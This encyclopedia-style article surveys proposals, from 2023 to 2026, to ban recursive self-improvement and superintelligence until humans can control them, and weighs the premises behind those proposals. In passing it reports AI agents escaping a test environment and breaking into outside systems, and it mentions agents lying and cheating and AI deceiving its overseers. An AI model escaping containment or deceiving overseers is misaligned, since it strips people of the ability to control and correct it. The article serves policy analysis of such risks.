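# Proposals to prohibit recursive self-improvement and superintelligence until control is assured

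## What the proposals would forbid, and the terms they use

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, legislators and some governments have proposed forbidding certain kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) until humans can be sure of controlling them. Many of the proposals concern *superintelligence*, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Others concern *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), in which AI systems make better AI systems, which are then better at making the next ones. *Control*, in this debate, means humans' ability to direct, correct and shut down an AI system, even against the system's own tendencies.

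### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a neural network, a very long calculation that turns an input (a question, a page of code) into an output. The output depends on adjustable numbers called *weights*. Current models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the paper and have drafted a treaty to halt the approach to superintelligence.

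Developers set a network's weights through training rather than writing them by hand. In the first stage, the developer's software makes the network predict the next fragment of text from an enormous collection, measures the error, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this with new batches of text for weeks or months. The total amount of arithmetic is the *training compute*, which developers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, from the American company OpenAI.

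Much of the worry about control starts with how models are built. A programmer can fix unwanted behavior in an ordinary program by finding the line responsible and changing it, but a model has no such line. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or adjust its weights by hand to give it a particular goal.

Training compute is only a rough gauge of what a model can do, because methods improve. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that over the past decade investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year and computing power per dollar about 1.5-fold. Together these roughly account for the fourfold yearly growth in the largest training runs. Over the same period, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. At that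 rate, a developer needs only about 1/27 as much compute to match a three-year-old model, which is a problem for any law that sets its threshold at a fixed number of operations.

*Post-training* follows the first stage. In one part of it, the model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task many times, an automatic check marks which attempts succeeded, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large group of researchers, finds that gains in capability come increasingly from post-training techniques and from letting a finished model use more computing power while it produces an answer.

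*Inference* means running a trained model. The model's weights are stored in a file, so a company can load them onto thousands of chips and run thousands of copies at once. Inference and training overlap in practice, because each attempt a model makes during trial-and-reward training is inference.

AI systems can take part in nearly all of this. They write and debug the training code, and they generate practice problems and synthetic text where human material runs short. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve, which combines a language model's suggestions with search and automatic scoring, has improved algorithms and some of the infrastructure that AI development relies on. Models can also help choose what to investigate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems in some situations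 predict better than human experts which research ideas will work, and that they now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

### The loop of recursive self-improvement

These contributions can feed on one another:

1. A developer trains a model that can do part of the work of AI research.
2. The developer runs many copies of it, which enlarges the research workforce.
3. The larger workforce finds better algorithms, data and training methods.
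4. With these the developer trains a successor that is better at AI research.
5. The successor replaces the old model, takes over a larger share of the work, and the loop starts again at the second step.

The second step can be very large. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. AI that helps design better chips creates a similar loop in hardware, but new chips require years of manufacturing and construction, while developers can use a better model for further research almost immediately. Most of the discussion therefore concerns software.

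Writers disagree about how much of the work of improving AI must be done by AI itself to count as "recursive self-improvement". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon peter out. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, which Anthropic says the field has not yet achieved. The industry therefore already practises recursive self-improvement by Ord's definition, but not by Anthropic's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates three easily confused claims: that AI assists research, that improvements in AI strengthen this assistance, and that the process can keep itself going without people.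 Evidence for the first claim does not establish the other two.

### Good's argument and its proviso

The idea that such a loop might keep accelerating dates to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

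"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the conclusion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. Ord states the usual model in one line. Let A be the capability of AI systems, and let it grow at the rate

dA/dt = kAʳ

where k is a constant and r describes the returns. If r equals 1, doubling the capability doubles the rate of progress, and A grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If r is less than 1, each doubling of capability yields less than a doubling of the rate, and growth falls behind an exponential. If r is greater than 1, growth outruns every exponential and the equation sends A to infinity at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Some limit would intervene first, though possibly only after capabilities had risen a very long way.

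He also argues that the equation leaves out the *generation time*, which is how long one round of the loop takes. Suppose the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Then infinitely many rounds fit into two years. But if every round takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year, and A can never reach infinity on a fixed date, however large the improvement in each round. Three months is a realistic minimum, since Chan and colleagues note that a training run can currently take that long or longer, although developers may get around this by improving one model repeatedly in post-training. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration driven by AI that packs years of ordinary progress into months or less, which doesn't require infinite growth. The term has that sense in most of the proposals' supporting arguments.

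People who quote Good's paper tend to leave out two parts of it, as the filmmaker James Barrat observes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The first is the opening claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", so Good was arguing for haste. The second is a condition on the sentence about the last invention, which holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

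Under Good's proviso, people build the machine first, and the machine then explains how to control it. If it turns out not to be docile, nobody can learn the method. The proposals to prohibit superintelligence keep Good's condition but reverse his order, requiring that people know how to control the machine before anyone may build it. Good seems to have lost confidence later in life. According to his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, he wrote in an unpublished autobiographical note in 1998 that he suspected an ultraintelligent machine would lead to human extinction.

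### Three things a ban could be aimed at

Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, writing in the Mail & Guardian, distinguishes superintelligence, which is a level of capability, from recursive self-improvement, which is a method of improvement. Some proposals also single out *self-replication*, in which an AI system makes a running copy of itself on other computers without human help. A law has to distinguish all three, because each can occur without the others. Discussions often treat them as one danger, since a system that improved itself might become superintelligent and then spread beyond its owner's machines.

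A company could break a ban on superintelligence without using AI for any of the research and without the system copying itself. Its human researchers could reach superintelligence by training familiar designs on vastly more chips, then run the result on a sealed network. The literature includes this route as a serious possibility. Genewein and colleagues list scaling as one path to superintelligence, alongside recursive improvement, new AI paradigms and large collectives of AI agents, and they expect that several paths could run in parallel.

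Recursive self-improvement can occur without superintelligence or self-replication. A company might have AI agents redesign the software that trains them, with no human direction. Each generation might do this better than the last for about a year, until the gains run out. This would meet even Anthropic's strict definition of recursive self-improvement. The agents would not be superintelligent, because they would still be poor at most tasks other than programming, and they would not have self-replicated, because staff would have installed every version.

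Self-replication requires less ability than either recursive self-improvement or superintelligence. A mediocre agent that can read its own weights file and has obtained a password might copy the file to a rented server and run it there. The copy would be as capable as the original. Computer worms, which have no real intelligence, have spread from machine to machine since the 1980s.

A ban on recursive self-improvement alone would still let developers pursue superintelligence through scaling, and a ban on superintelligence alone would allow recursive self-improvement up to the forbidden level. Drafters can try to close these gaps by restricting earlier steps. To prevent superintelligence, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would restrict large training runs and certain kinds of research. They intend it to take effect before anyone builds an AI system that can automate AI research.

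The definition of "superintelligence" also varies. Good compared his machine with any single person, however clever. Scher and colleagues define it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, while Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a system more capable than large organisations of humans. A machine that outperformed every individual scientist but not a well-run laboratory of a thousand could meet Good's definition but not Google DeepMind's.

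### Pause, pacing, red line and prohibition

The proposals differ as much in the kind of rule as in what the rule covers. A *pause* stops an activity for a time. *Pacing* slows the activity without forbidding any end point. Ord thinks recursive self-improvement might warrant restrictions including speed limits on how much capability may rise per month, which are pacing, and enforced stops whenever AI systems reach certain levels, which are pauses. Chan and colleagues likewise suggest that policymakers consider limits on how far capabilities may increase within a given period. Companies have endorsed such measures in principle. Scientific American reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported having a way "to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier while society and safety research catch up.

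A *red line* is a specific capability, behaviour or use that is prohibited whatever its benefits. One example would be an AI system replicating itself without authorisation. The prohibition has no expiry date, and there is no promise to lift it.

The debate centres on the *prohibition with a condition for lifting*, which bars developers from building something until somebody has shown, or enough people have agreed, that a stated condition holds. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues take as their starting point, calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control and strong public support. In the Mail & Guardian, Ohemeng-Boamah proposes prohibiting a process, recursive self-improvement, instead of a level of capability, until people can reliably limit the computing resources and autonomy that it would require.

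A conditional prohibition can look like a long pause for years, and Scher and colleagues expect that theirs might last for decades. But when a pause expires, developers may go ahead unless somebody stops them, while a conditional prohibition stays in force until somebody shows that its condition has been met. If nobody ever can, the ban is in effect permanent, so the wording of the condition matters as much as the wording of the ban.

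Whether any such law would be justified and workable depends on several remaining questions. What exactly would each proposal require, and is every premise of the argument that control must come first sound? Can a statute define superintelligence before anyone has seen it, or distinguish forbidden self-improvement from a programmer's everyday use of AI tools? What evidence would justify ending the ban, and who would judge it? Could states check one another's compliance, for instance by counting and monitoring chips? Would a prohibition work better than slowing development, licensing developers or continuing as now?

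## The public calls since 2023 and what each one asks

### A six-month pause, 2023

The first call to attract wide attention was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. It called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", the model OpenAI had released eight days earlier. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to check. Work on less powerful systems could continue.

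The letter also said that people should develop powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable, but it did not make the end of the pause depend on that confidence. A laboratory could have resumed training after six months without going against the request, even if experts had not agreed on any protocols.

The letter also left unclear which systems the pause covered. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training compute, so another company could not be sure whether its next model would be "more powerful". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. In practice the signatories were worried about scale, since they objected to a race towards ever larger models.

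More than 30,000 people signed the letter, among them Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers of AI's social effects thought it distracted from harms that existing systems were already causing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short, and argued in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. FLI conceded in *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) that nobody had heeded the letter.

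Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It was easier for them to sign because it contained no demand to stop any work.

### Red lines, 2024 and 2025

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on shared risks. Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao were among those who signed the resulting statement. It set red lines for AI systems in five areas: copying or improving themselves, seeking power, helping people make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own, and deceiving their designers or regulators about any of this.

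The item on copying and improvement is the earliest prominent version of a demand that returned in 2026. The scientists wrote that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". They counted the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies, so the item covers both self-replication and recursive self-improvement. The wording is strict in two ways. "Be able to" forbids the ability itself, so a system that could copy itself but never had would still violate the rule. "Approval and assistance" requires a person to take part in the work, so signing off on it would not be enough.

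The scientists set no time limit on these restrictions and no condition for lifting them. They wanted governments to require developers to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to adopt matching national rules to keep the lines from being crossed. Their statement was not binding, and they had no power to enact these measures.

The idea reached a much larger public in September 2025, when campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the opening of the UN General Assembly. An encyclopedia article, *Global call for AI red lines*, names three non-profit organisers: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. They addressed governments rather than laboratories. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* quotes the central sentence, calling for "an international agreement on clear and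 verifiable red lines". According to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025), the signatories wanted governments to reach the agreement by the end of 2026. The prohibitions themselves would have no end date.

More than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations have signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to its press release. They include nine former heads of state or ministers and, according to MLex, ten Nobel laureates and senior staff and founders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. So many could agree partly because the letter leaves governments to choose which uses and behaviours are too dangerous to allow. Signatories worried about engineered pandemics did not have to agree with those worried about self-improving AI. The campaign cites past agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents.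 The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, so it fits awkwardly with the campaign's insistence on verifiable rules.

Semafor doubted from the start that the United States and China, home to the most powerful models, would act. It compared the series of expert appeals to "screaming into the void". By early October 2026, with less than three months left, governments had not announced the kind of agreement the letter requested. A joint call by 22 leaders in September came closest, but it contains no red lines.

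### The Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025

In its second large campaign, FLI replaced the six-month limit with a condition and changed what it sought to stop. The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and there is also "strong public buy-in".

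The sentence is short, but much depends on its wording:

- **Development.** The prohibition covers building a superintelligence as well as releasing one, so a company that trained such a system and kept it on a sealed network would still break the rule.
- **Both conditions.** Scientists could not end the ban without the public, or the public without the scientists. What would count as consensus or as buy-in, the statement leaves open.
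- **"Not lifted before".** The conditions are necessary, and the sentence does not make them sufficient. A government could keep the ban after both had been met.
- **No addressee.** Only legislatures and treaties can prohibit anything in the legal sense, yet the sentence names no government, and no body to decide when the conditions hold.

The campaign's own texts also define superintelligence differently. The preamble to the statement describes systems that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), describes systems that outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. Suppose a system surpassed every human at mathematics, programming, law and medical diagnosis but was still poor at learning an unfamiliar job or reading a tense meeting.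 It might well meet the announcement's definition but not the preamble's. AI progress has been uneven in roughly this way, so the difference could change by years when the prohibition took effect.

Signatories disagree on how drastic their request is. In comments that Hardin collects, Russell denies that it is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and calls it a requirement for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, says in the same announcement that experts want to ban superintelligence. Which description is more accurate depends on whether anyone can meet the conditions. If researchers found a convincing method of control within five years, the rule would work much like drug approval.

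The signatories disagree about that too. The actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence a power that people could "by definition" neither understand nor control, and if he is right, research can never satisfy the first condition. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks superintelligence is completely unnecessary. But Bengio writes about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so he expects it may be possible to build it safely. His own test is stricter than the one he signed, because he wants systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment (the system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) or through malicious use. A system that obeyed its owner perfectly could still fail this test, because the owner might be a terrorist. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official of the US National Security Council, is less strict in one respect. He says only that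 the technology must not be "unleashed" until its developers know it cannot escape human control, which would not necessarily stop them from building it.

The signatories are unusually varied. They include Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and is one of five Nobel laureates on the list. The right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed, as did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Other signatories include two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. FLI launched the call with a poll in which 64% of Americans agreed that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety and control.

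The campaign appealed to people partly because it no longer asked for a general slowdown. Hardin presents the alternative as secure innovation with controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. But developers build many such tools on the same general-purpose models that they are making more capable every few months, so a rule strict enough to stop progress toward superintelligence would probably affect some of the tools as well.

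The statement has influenced drafters of treaties and legislation more than it has influenced developers. Scher and colleagues based their treaty on it, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence outright. The newsletter *AI 185 Preference Cascade* said that week that it was suddenly "not so crazy" to think such a bill might pass.

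### The turn to recursive self-improvement, summer 2026

No company says that it has built a superintelligence, so inspectors enforcing a ban on superintelligence would at first have nothing to prohibit, but AI systems that help build their successors already exist. In June 2026, Anthropic warned of severe risks from recursive self-improvement and backed the option of a pause. FLI responded the next day that the world was approaching a "runaway to superintelligence" and referred back to the letter it had published three years earlier.

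By September, Anthropic had said that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an explainer by the Associated Press. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people still supervise it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and FLI's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the work speeds up as AI takes over more of it, because AI operates much faster than people. He called the pursuit of full autonomy "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, was calmer, saying that researchers have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next, and that attempts to have AI train new AI have so far brought small improvements and no big creative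 leaps.

Thickstun's point matters for any proposed ban. Banning all AI assistance in AI research would outlaw ordinary practice at every major developer. A ban limited to fully autonomous improvement would not currently affect any work that companies admit to doing. The calls of 2026 fall at various points between these two extremes.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter by employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask for a ban, and it leaves open whether and when to use those tools. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The letter carries weight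 because some of the signatories could slow their own laboratories. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who reproduces the letter in his newsletter, lists chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

In September, Bengio called for an actual prohibition, according to BOL News. The outlet reports that he wanted to ban *fully autonomous* recursive self-improvement: AI systems should not be allowed to develop more capable successors independently if this could take them beyond meaningful human oversight. It does not quote him directly, so his exact wording is uncertain. It also refers to his post of 11 September, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, but there he sets out to explain the misbehaviour of AI agents before "concluding what to do about it".

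The ban as BOL News describes it would be narrow. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that what it would prohibit is not happening yet, so neither would have to change its current practice. The ban would first affect a company that wanted to remove the last people from the process. That company could stay within the ban by keeping a few employees to approve whatever the AI proposed, if their approval counted as "meaningful" oversight. Some online critics doubted that governments could enforce such a ban without monitoring training systems and computing infrastructure around the world, and others expected it to hold back innovation.

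In his speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, Bengio proposed that nobody should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers should have to show independent experts that each system is safe to train and deploy (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Governments would license frontier AI as they license medicines and aircraft, and require liability insurance. He did not mention recursive self-improvement, but his proposal covers far more than a ban on autonomous self-improvement would, because it applies to every frontier system, however people built it, and puts the burden of proof on the developer before training begins. A week earlier, in the Straits Times interview *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*, he had compared the task to nuclear arms control and spoken of treaties, institutions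 and time for society to prepare.

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, addressed self-improvement by name in a paper on the governance of AI dated 14 September. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, writes in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026) that Türk called on countries to press companies to limit its use immediately, until researchers have done the work needed to make it safe. In Brakel's paraphrase, the demand is only to "limit" self-improvement, so some could continue, and pressing companies requires no new law. Unlike in the 2025 statement, the condition for lifting the limit depends on research alone and gives the public no say. Ten days later, campaigners at the AISC issued the *Civil Society Statement on RSI 2026*.

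### What heads of government asked for in September 2026

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Recent events had given them reason to expect attention. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta had then disclosed break-ins by their own systems during testing. In the days before the launch, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman and Musk had all called for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

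The text has 22 signatories from 20 countries, according to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen as president of the European Commission. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The other 18 signatories are heads of state or government, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The call remains open, so the number may grow. The absences matter more than the count, and The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among them.

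The leaders make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
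3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

The leaders do not ask for a ban, a pause or a slowdown, and their text does not mention "superintelligence" or "recursive self-improvement". The Jakarta Post reports that they urged binding measures, but the text contains no binding rule. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the text creates no agency, sets no thresholds and establishes no compulsory testing regime. Even if the proposed institution were created, a system that crossed a threshold would trigger a meeting, and the text does not specify what the states would do there.

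The organisers deliberately left out a call for a slowdown to concentrate on managing risks, according to InfoCom's Greek report *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Stubb hoped to bring in the United States and China later. He personally favoured a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but left the institutional form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN.

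The leaders write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", which is the principle behind all the proposals for a ban. The request for testing before deployment is a weak way to secure it. A company could train a model, keep it in-house and use it to design its successor. Because no customer had received the model, the company could argue that it had not deployed anything and did not have to test it, even though the recursive self-improvement that campaigners fear had already begun. Bengio's requirement that developers prove a system is safe to train would apply earlier.

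António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the call. Brakel welcomed the proposed institution but also wanted binding and independent oversight, immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, and investment in hardware that would let countries verify a future agreement between China and the United States. He also warned governments not to shield the companies from liability. President Trump had taken the opposite side two days before the launch, when he vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, a call by AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of government to manage AI urgently, is close in tone to the leaders' text.

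### From a period to a condition, and from scale to process

| Call | What it would restrict | Addressed to | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Laboratories, then governments | At least six months |
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | AI able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance, and four other red lines | Governments and developers | No end stated |
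| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Uses and behaviours that governments would choose | Governments | No end stated; agreement due by the end of 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Nobody named | At least until scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet; tools for slowing automated AI development | US government | Not applicable |
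| Bengio's ban, as BOL News reports it, September 2026 | Fully autonomous recursive self-improvement | Not specified | Not specified |
| Türk's paper, as Brakel summarises it, September 2026 | Use of recursive self-improvement | Countries, to press companies | Until research has made it safe |
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, September 2026 | Nothing; testing, standards and an institution | Companies, governments, UN members | Not applicable |

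FLI's move from a fixed period to a condition addresses the most obvious defect of the 2023 letter. But while the end of a six-month pause is clear from the date, someone has to judge when a scientific consensus is broad enough or research has made a process safe. None of the calls specifies who would decide.

What the calls seek to restrict has moved from scale to capability and then to process, and each choice has a drawback. Training compute is the easiest to measure but only a rough gauge of ability. Superintelligence is closer to what people fear, but an inspector might recognise it only after a company had built it. Recursive self-improvement happens earlier and inside identifiable companies, so a regulator could in principle intervene in time, but no sharp line separates it from the everyday use of AI to write code. The shift wasn't strictly chronological, since the Beijing scientists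 had named recursive self-improvement in 2024, before most campaigners paid attention to it.

The most powerful signatories of the 2026 texts asked for the least. Chief scientists and chief executives asked for the means to slow down, and heads of government asked for tests and perhaps an institution. The people who demanded a prohibition cannot impose one. Leaders may regard a ban as premature or unworkable, and Stubb had another reason not to ask for one, since a milder text might still win over Washington and Beijing.

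## The argument that control must come first, premise by premise

The proposals differ in what they would forbid, but most of the case for them rests on the same five premises:

1. Once AI systems do enough of the work of AI research, their improvement can sustain itself without extra people or chips.
2. Improvement of that kind could outrun people's ability to check new systems and correct them.
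3. No present method assures control of a system far more capable than its overseers.
4. If people lost control of such a system, they could not get it back.
5. Researchers can work out how to control such a system before anyone builds it.

If all five premises are true, a developer who waits gives up some years of benefits, while one who goes ahead risks an irreversible loss. But some premises are better supported than others, and a ban on superintelligence depends on different premises from a ban on recursive self-improvement.

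### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Many technologies help improve themselves without causing runaway improvement. Better chips help engineers design the next chips, yet keeping up the pace of progress in computer hardware has taken more and more researchers, because the easy discoveries came first. For AI, the question is whether each round of improvement speeds up research more than the increasing difficulty of new discoveries slows it down.

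Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain the standard measure, the "returns to research". If doubling the number of researchers doubles software efficiency (how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power), the returns are 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, they are 2. Once AI systems are the researchers, doubling their efficiency lets a company run twice as many of them on the same chips. With returns above 1, each doubling of efficiency then arrives sooner than the one before.

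Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, calculate a timetable for this. They assume that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips stays the same. They use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the returns, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. In their calculation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. Each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. The nine doublings take 17 months in total, by which point a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

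A modest change in the ratio reverses the result. If each doubling took 20% longer than the last, nine of them would take nearly eight years, and progress would slow throughout.

The data cannot yet rule out the slow case. The 90% ranges around Ho and Whitfill's three estimates run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include returns below 1. The estimates also come from years in which companies were buying far more chips, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the progress credited to better software may have come from the hardware, which would make the true figure lower. Other gaps could make it higher, since most estimates leave out improvements in post-training, and one brilliant AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Ord similarly points out that many of the models track how cheaply AI can do human-level research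 and leave out gains in intelligence.

Chan and colleagues' timetable starts from full automation, which no company has reached. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They score models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They estimate that the loop would sustain itself if a one-point improvement in a model made AI research about 15% more productive. The extra research would then make algorithms about 15% more efficient, which would raise the score by roughly another point and allow the cycle to repeat.

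To see how close the industry is, they compare two Claude models 16 points apart. When the earlier one came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a one-point gain leads to a further gain of a little over half a point, which leads to another of about a third of a point, and the effect fades unless the company adds people or chips.

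Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% a point over the same 16 points. But recent gains per point can be larger than the average. If productivity doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, each of those four points would be worth 19%, and the loop would already have crossed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

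The two papers are closer than their headlines suggest. Chan and colleagues cite the economists' work and accept that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They are more confident than the economists that AI will get past the obstacles that remain, and three of these obstacles seem serious:

- **Experiments need chips.** Researchers test ideas by training models, and small tests may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. If experiments have to grow in step with the biggest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone cannot produce an explosion. Nobody knows whether they do.
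- **AI may speed up only part of the work.** Suppose training a model has two equally expensive steps, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost only halves, because the other step costs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI's uneven abilities to produce "growth spurts" that stall in this way.
- **Faster AI research may not mean better AI in general.** Systems learn quickly where a computer can mark the answer, as in programming and mathematics. They may learn much more slowly in biology, where feedback comes from slow and costly experiments.

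In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would accelerate threefold by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Those forecasts predate most of the recent growth in AI-written code. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, partly because almost all of that evidence depends on what companies choose to publish.

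The premise is only that the loop *can* sustain itself, which is reasonable to believe on the evidence. Claims that it will, or that give a date, go beyond the data.

### Whether growth would outrun checking

By the end of the 17 months that Chan and colleagues describe, AI is progressing ten times as fast as today. If a company then spent six weeks testing a new model while continuing its research, its newest systems would be ahead of the tested one by more than a year of progress at today's pace. Parliaments and courts would fall behind much sooner.

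Ord thinks the speed matters partly because recursive self-improvement accelerates capabilities more than it accelerates safety research, deliberation inside the company or society's ability to understand what is happening. It also makes for larger jumps from one model to the next, so people may never get to use a moderately dangerous system and learn from its failures before a very dangerous one replaces it.

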